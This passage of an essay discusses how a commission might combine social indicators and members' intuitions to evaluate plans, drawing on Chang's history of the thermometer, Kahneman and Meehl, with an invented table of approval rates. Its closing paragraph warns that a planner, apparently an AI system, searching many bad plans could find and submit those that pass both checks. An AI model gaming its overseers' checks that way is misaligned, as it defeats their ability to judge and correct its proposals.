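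Karnofsky is unusually open about this, but everyone who builds an index does something similar. When the Human Development Index valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents, economists objected that the price was absurd, and they didn't need another indicator to see it. Marc Simard, commenting on Karnofsky's series, points out that a very religious society would have chosen different measures, such as church attendance. It might then have disagreed with Karnofsky about which changes were progress and which were decline.

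People therefore accept an indicator partly because it gives high scores to societies they already recognize as good. They can make that comparison for Sweden or Botswana but not for a society they cannot picture, so the commission cannot check its indicators in the one case it has to decide. Advocates of indicators cannot answer this objection by citing intuition's poor record, because the indicators depend on intuition too.

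The history of the thermometer offers a partial answer. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold. Later they trusted the readings over their senses. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, though its temperature is the same. For heat too intense to touch, scientists compared different instruments with each other. A measure that starts from intuition can therefore correct it, and can eventually be used where intuition can't judge.

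This answer works best for measures, such as the number of deaths, that have a simple connection to something people care about. It works less well for life satisfaction or GDP, whose connection to good lives depends on how people live. Thermometers also differ from these measures because no planner was trying to raise their readings.

### Using each to check the other

The commission can use both indicators and intuition. As an officer in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman redesigned the interviews that assigned recruits to their roles. The interviewers' general impressions had predicted almost nothing, so he made them score six traits separately, using factual questions about each recruit's past. When they complained that he was turning them into robots, he let them add an intuitive rating at the end. He reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that this rating predicted performance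 about as well as the six scores combined. Intuition became useful once the interviewers had gathered the facts in a disciplined way.

Meehl described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. The broken leg clearly matters more than his past habits, even if no formula includes it. Meehl warned that people find such exceptions far too often, so they should overrule the formula only for clear, specific facts. "Children would be raised without knowing any adult well" might qualify, but "this future feels cold" would not. A vague feeling might still justify a search for the fact behind it, as the unease of OpenAI's testers did.

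Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones pass a check by indicators, while 60% of good plans and 30% of bad ones pass a check by the members' intuitions. If the errors of the two checks are unrelated, combining them gives the following results.

| Result | Good plans | Bad plans |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 54% | 6% |
| Only the indicators approve | 36% | 14% |
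| Only intuition approves | 6% | 24% |
| Both reject | 4% | 56% |

Requiring both favorable indicator forecasts and members' intuitive approval would block most bad plans but also reject nearly half the good ones, including changes like inoculation that people dislike at first. The commission would do better to treat disagreement between the two as a reason to investigate, for example by asking for more facts or trying part of the plan in one town. It should also record its members' impressions before they see the forecasts, since people tend to give numbers too much weight.

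The assumption that the errors are unrelated might hold for plans written by officials who were not trying to exploit either check. But a planner that can examine a thousand bad plans would find about sixty that pass both, and if it is searching for approval, it will submit those.
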